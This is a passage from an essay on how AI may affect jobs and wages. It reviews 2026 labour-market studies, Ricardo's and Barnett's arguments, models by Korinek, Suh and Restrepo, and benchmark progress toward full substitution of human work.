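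Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who fails to get work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the programmers' payroll but is not unemployed. Many of the young women who would have been telephone operators similarly took other jobs. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with years in which AI may already have been doing some harm, so they would have more trouble detecting a gradual effect than a sudden one.

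At the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, divided workers by how exposed their occupations were to AI and how steadily they usually worked. Since July 2023, the chance of leaving unemployment in a given month has fallen most for steady workers in exposed occupations. But they make up a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most about a third of the overall decline. Workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half, so something besides AI is slowing the job market for everyone. This helps explain why the Yale Budget Lab found no link between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in an October analysis, reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

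Some of the findings conflict. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Kaymak, by contrast, found a larger rise in exposed occupations. Economists measure exposure in several ways, which may explain the difference and is a reason not to rely heavily on either result alone.

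The Stanford researchers also point out that hiring of young people in exposed jobs began to fall around 2022, when AI could do very little. Interest rates started rising that March, months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for other causes, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. By then AI was good enough and common enough at work to be a plausible cause. AI probably explains part of the weak market for young workers, though no one has yet determined how much.

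The evidence on pay is thinner and conflicting. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that firms had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They measured exposure by what people actually use Anthropic's AI, Claude, to do. In the occupations with the most use, they report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable loss of jobs, with the worst effects among the lowest paid. If they are right, the result resembles Wicksell's estates, where everyone kept working but for lower pay.

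Goldman's economists expect about another year of calm before AI starts to displace more people. They think a recession could make this happen sooner, because earlier automation displaced workers during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

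We can use figures like these to test how quickly people adjust to present AI, and whether the damage spreads from young workers in a few occupations to everyone else, but not what would happen if AI could replace people in every job. Telephone operators could become secretaries because switchboards couldn't type letters, and a graduate who can't find work as a programmer today can still look for a job that AI can't do. The employment figures for 2026 don't show whether AI will later be able to do that job too.

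## When AI can also do the new jobs

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* in 2026. The essay calls the fear of mass unemployment from AI a rebranded lump-of-labour fallacy. Farming employed about a third of American workers early in the twentieth century and about 2 per cent by 2017, but the people who left the farms found other jobs. After spreadsheets arrived, the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. The firm argues that AI could leave people without work only if human wants "suddenly freeze at the exact moment intelligence gets cheap".

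The firm has an obvious interest in people believing this, but it is right that wants show no sign of running out. However, it wrongly assumes that new wants must create new work for people. Farmhands and telephone operators could move to work that the machines couldn't do, but under full substitution AI and robots could do the new work too. Whatever customers bought with the money they saved, most of that money would go to the owners of the machines. The total amount of work could grow tenfold while the part people are paid for shrank, so people can fear this without assuming that the amount of work is fixed.

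New kinds of job may not help much either. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that people could already do. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer, judging it and trying again, all of which people could already do. A machine that could do all the small tasks could presumably do a new combination of them as soon as somebody thought of it.

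Ricardo's defence of machinery assumed that machines could not do all the work themselves. He argued in his chapter on machinery that a country should not discourage machines, because that would drive capital abroad, and capital at home always creates some demand for labour. The reason, he noted in passing, was that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", who also have to help make it. In a letter to McCulloch of 30 June 1821 (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, 2005), he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labour did, there "would be no demand for labour", and only capitalists who could buy or hire a machine could consume anything.

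Ricardo was too gloomy about the demand for labour, for a reason that economists usually credit to Ricardo himself.

### Reports and designs

Suppose an hour on an AI computer produces either 100 reports or 50 designs, while an hour of a person's time produces one report or a tenth of a design. The computer is better at both, but it gives up half a design for every report it writes, while a person gives up only a tenth. People therefore have a comparative advantage in reports, meaning they give up less of other goods to make one. If 100 people each spend an hour writing reports, they free an hour of the computer's time, which produces 50 designs. Those people could have produced only ten designs in that hour.

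So people still have useful work in this example, but their pay is limited. The computer writes a hundred reports in the hour a person takes to write one, so nobody will pay a person more than a hundredth of the computer's rental price for an hour of report-writing. If the computer rents for $500 an hour, people can earn at most $5 an hour, and if the rental price then falls to $50, they can earn at most 50 cents. Reports get cheaper too, so an hour's wage still buys one report, but it buys a tenth as much land or energy unless those also become cheaper.

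Charles Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage can show who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. It applies today even to the billion or so people in Africa who can't afford a healthy diet.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argued that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In his example, an AI doctor creates $1,000 of value in an appointment and a human doctor creates $200, but the same computing power would create $2,000 if it were used for electrical engineering. The computing power should therefore go to engineering, and the human doctor should see the patient.

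This argument holds only while computing power is scarce enough to have much more valuable uses elsewhere. The AI doctor is worth $800 more than the human one, so if the best remaining use of the computing power were worth only $500, the AI should see the patient. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for AI.

Smith also says the argument depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit because people don't need any, but they do need energy, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith emphasised that he had only ever said that good jobs were possible, and he favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He thinks the danger may never arise, since chip factories keep getting more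 expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy.

### Wages too low to live on

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how badly wages could do. Barnett, who wrote the article for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a standard formula in which output equals A × L^a × K^b. L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The wage, as on Wicksell's estates, equals what one more worker adds to output. If a and b add up to 1, so that doubling both labour and capital doubles output, this gives

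wage = (1 − α) × A × (K/L)^α

where α is another name for b. Apart from technology, all that matters is the amount of capital per worker.

Barnett counts an AI that can do everything a person can as another worker. Suppose α is a third and AI increases the number of workers a thousandfold. If capital and technology stay the same, wages fall to a tenth, because the cube root of 1,000 is ten. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages don't change.

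AI could multiply faster than capital, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and physical capital such as railways grows more slowly. But AI would also help people build and invent things, and Barnett thinks this might keep wages up for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because investment cannot produce more land. With land in the formula, a and b add up to less than 1. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts wages in half. Technology would have to double to make up for this, and it can't keep improving forever. Barnett calculates that growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

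Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. This floor disappears if an AI can do a person's work for less than it costs to feed them. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds don't come from the formula and cover only wages. He is broadly optimistic about how people will live, since they could have income from investments, governments or charity.

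One objection is that Barnett treats AI as more of the same kind of labour that people supply. Real AI will be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others, so people can specialise and may produce more when there is more AI. This is true, but it doesn't protect their wages. In the example of reports and designs, the computer is 100 times as productive as a person at one task and 500 times at the other, so computers and people are far from interchangeable. Cheaper computing still lowers the ceiling on wages, because people's work sells for less even if they do as much of it as before.

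*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than existing estimates suggest. This is mildly reassuring about the near future, but the estimates are based on machines that could do only some of the work, so they are a poor guide to AI that can do all of it.

### Two models of the last tasks

Korinek and Suh model work as small tasks, which machines take over in order of difficulty. The economy needs every kind of task, and more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But as those tasks dwindle, the whole workforce competes for them, which can push wages back down.

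In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages rise to nearly seven times their pre-automation level by the time machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent, returning to their pre-automation level when machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks and people are still needed for the rest.

This example holds the amount of capital fixed. If people save and build more machines, wages can keep rising as long as some tasks remain that only people can do. They rise forever if tasks can get harder without limit and the very hard ones are common enough. But if there is a hardest task people can do, and machines learn to do it, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening within 20 years and within five, and wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as usual. In another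 simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, and wages collapse, then recover once people have built enough new capital.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves that, in its model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work and that its supply grows without limit. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some of the rest, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would do the same work. Because output grows with computing power but wages don't, the labour share falls towards zero.

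In his proof, he imagines a representative group of workers leaving to work the old way, without AI. They would produce as much as they used to. In an efficient economy this move can't increase total output, so the workers must already have been adding at least that much before they left, and in a competitive market they earn what they add.

The two models agree more than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without AI, and in Korinek and Suh's example wages also end up no lower than they began, though workers lose all their earlier gains. Restrepo's result also applies only to total wages, so some workers can do worse than before. If a new algorithm suddenly automates the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, their pay drops at once.

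The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But workers who left to produce things without AI would need land and energy too, and they would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts that if land and energy are scarce, his argument applies only to wages and rents added together, so it offers little reassurance to a worker who owns no land. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, while Barnett expects AI to be constrained by their limits, and this explains much of their disagreement.

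In Restrepo's model, if AI also does scientific research, wages keep rising with technology, though more slowly than output. This case gives some support to Smith's claim that AI's time will become ever more valuable. If AI doesn't do research, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level.

### Priests, judges and horses

People may prefer that other people do some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of this work could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Smith imagines a society with an income of $10 million per person, where the rich happily pay $300 for a haircut.

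Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His doubt seems right about medicine, but less so about jobs where people specifically want a human to do the work. Computers play chess much better than people do, but people still pay to watch other people play. Computing power can't replace those human players, so Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply to them. Whether jobs like these could support everyone depends on how much of their income people choose to spend on this kind of work.

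People also kept horses for sport and pleasure after the car arrived, but far fewer. Dillon reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, as Smith admits, but they also took up city land and their keepers' time. Motor vehicles made better use of both, so they displaced horses roughly as Ricardo's horses had displaced farm workers.

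The comparison with horses is a fair warning about what can happen to the market value of work, but a worse guide to what will happen to people. When horses were no longer worth keeping, their owners got rid of them. Unlike horses, people own the machines, though very unequally, and many can vote to tax them. People are also much better than horses at learning new work, but this helps their wages only while there is work that AI can't do more cheaply.

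### How near full substitution is

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that the best result had reached only 4.17 per cent by March 2026. Almost all the progress came in the next eight months. In November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

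Scores vary a great deal with the kind of task. Tawil also describes GDPval, an OpenAI test whose tasks take a professional seven hours on average, while many projects in the Remote Labor Index would take several days. On part of GDPval, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as at least equal to a human professional's 83 per cent of the time.

A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do all human work. The index covers only projects that freelancers can do at a computer, so it leaves out physical work, such as building, nursing and cooking, and much of what employees do, such as working with the same colleagues for years. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails on more than half the projects, so people have to check its work to find the failures. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the cost of this human checking, rather than the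 cost of automation, as the real limit on growth. Checking may provide work for a while, although AI could learn to do that too.

An AI that outperforms individual workers may still do worse than a team of them. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, imagine coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers who score the reverse. The product needs both skills, so either specialist working alone has an overall score of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each scores 5. An AI with an overall score of 3 would outperform each specialist but not the team. Imas and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy an AI's skill for the price of the computing power, which takes away the extra pay people earn for a rare skill.

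Physical work may be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing power than mathematics. If physical tasks take enough computing power, people could go on doing them, and earning a real share of income from them, for a long time. They could do so permanently only if computing power stopped growing or some of the work was impossible to automate. The paper cites an estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^22 operations a second in 2025. Restrepo puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18, so those computers would match between ten thousand and a million brains. An AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, but computing power still seems scarce in the way Smith's argument requires.
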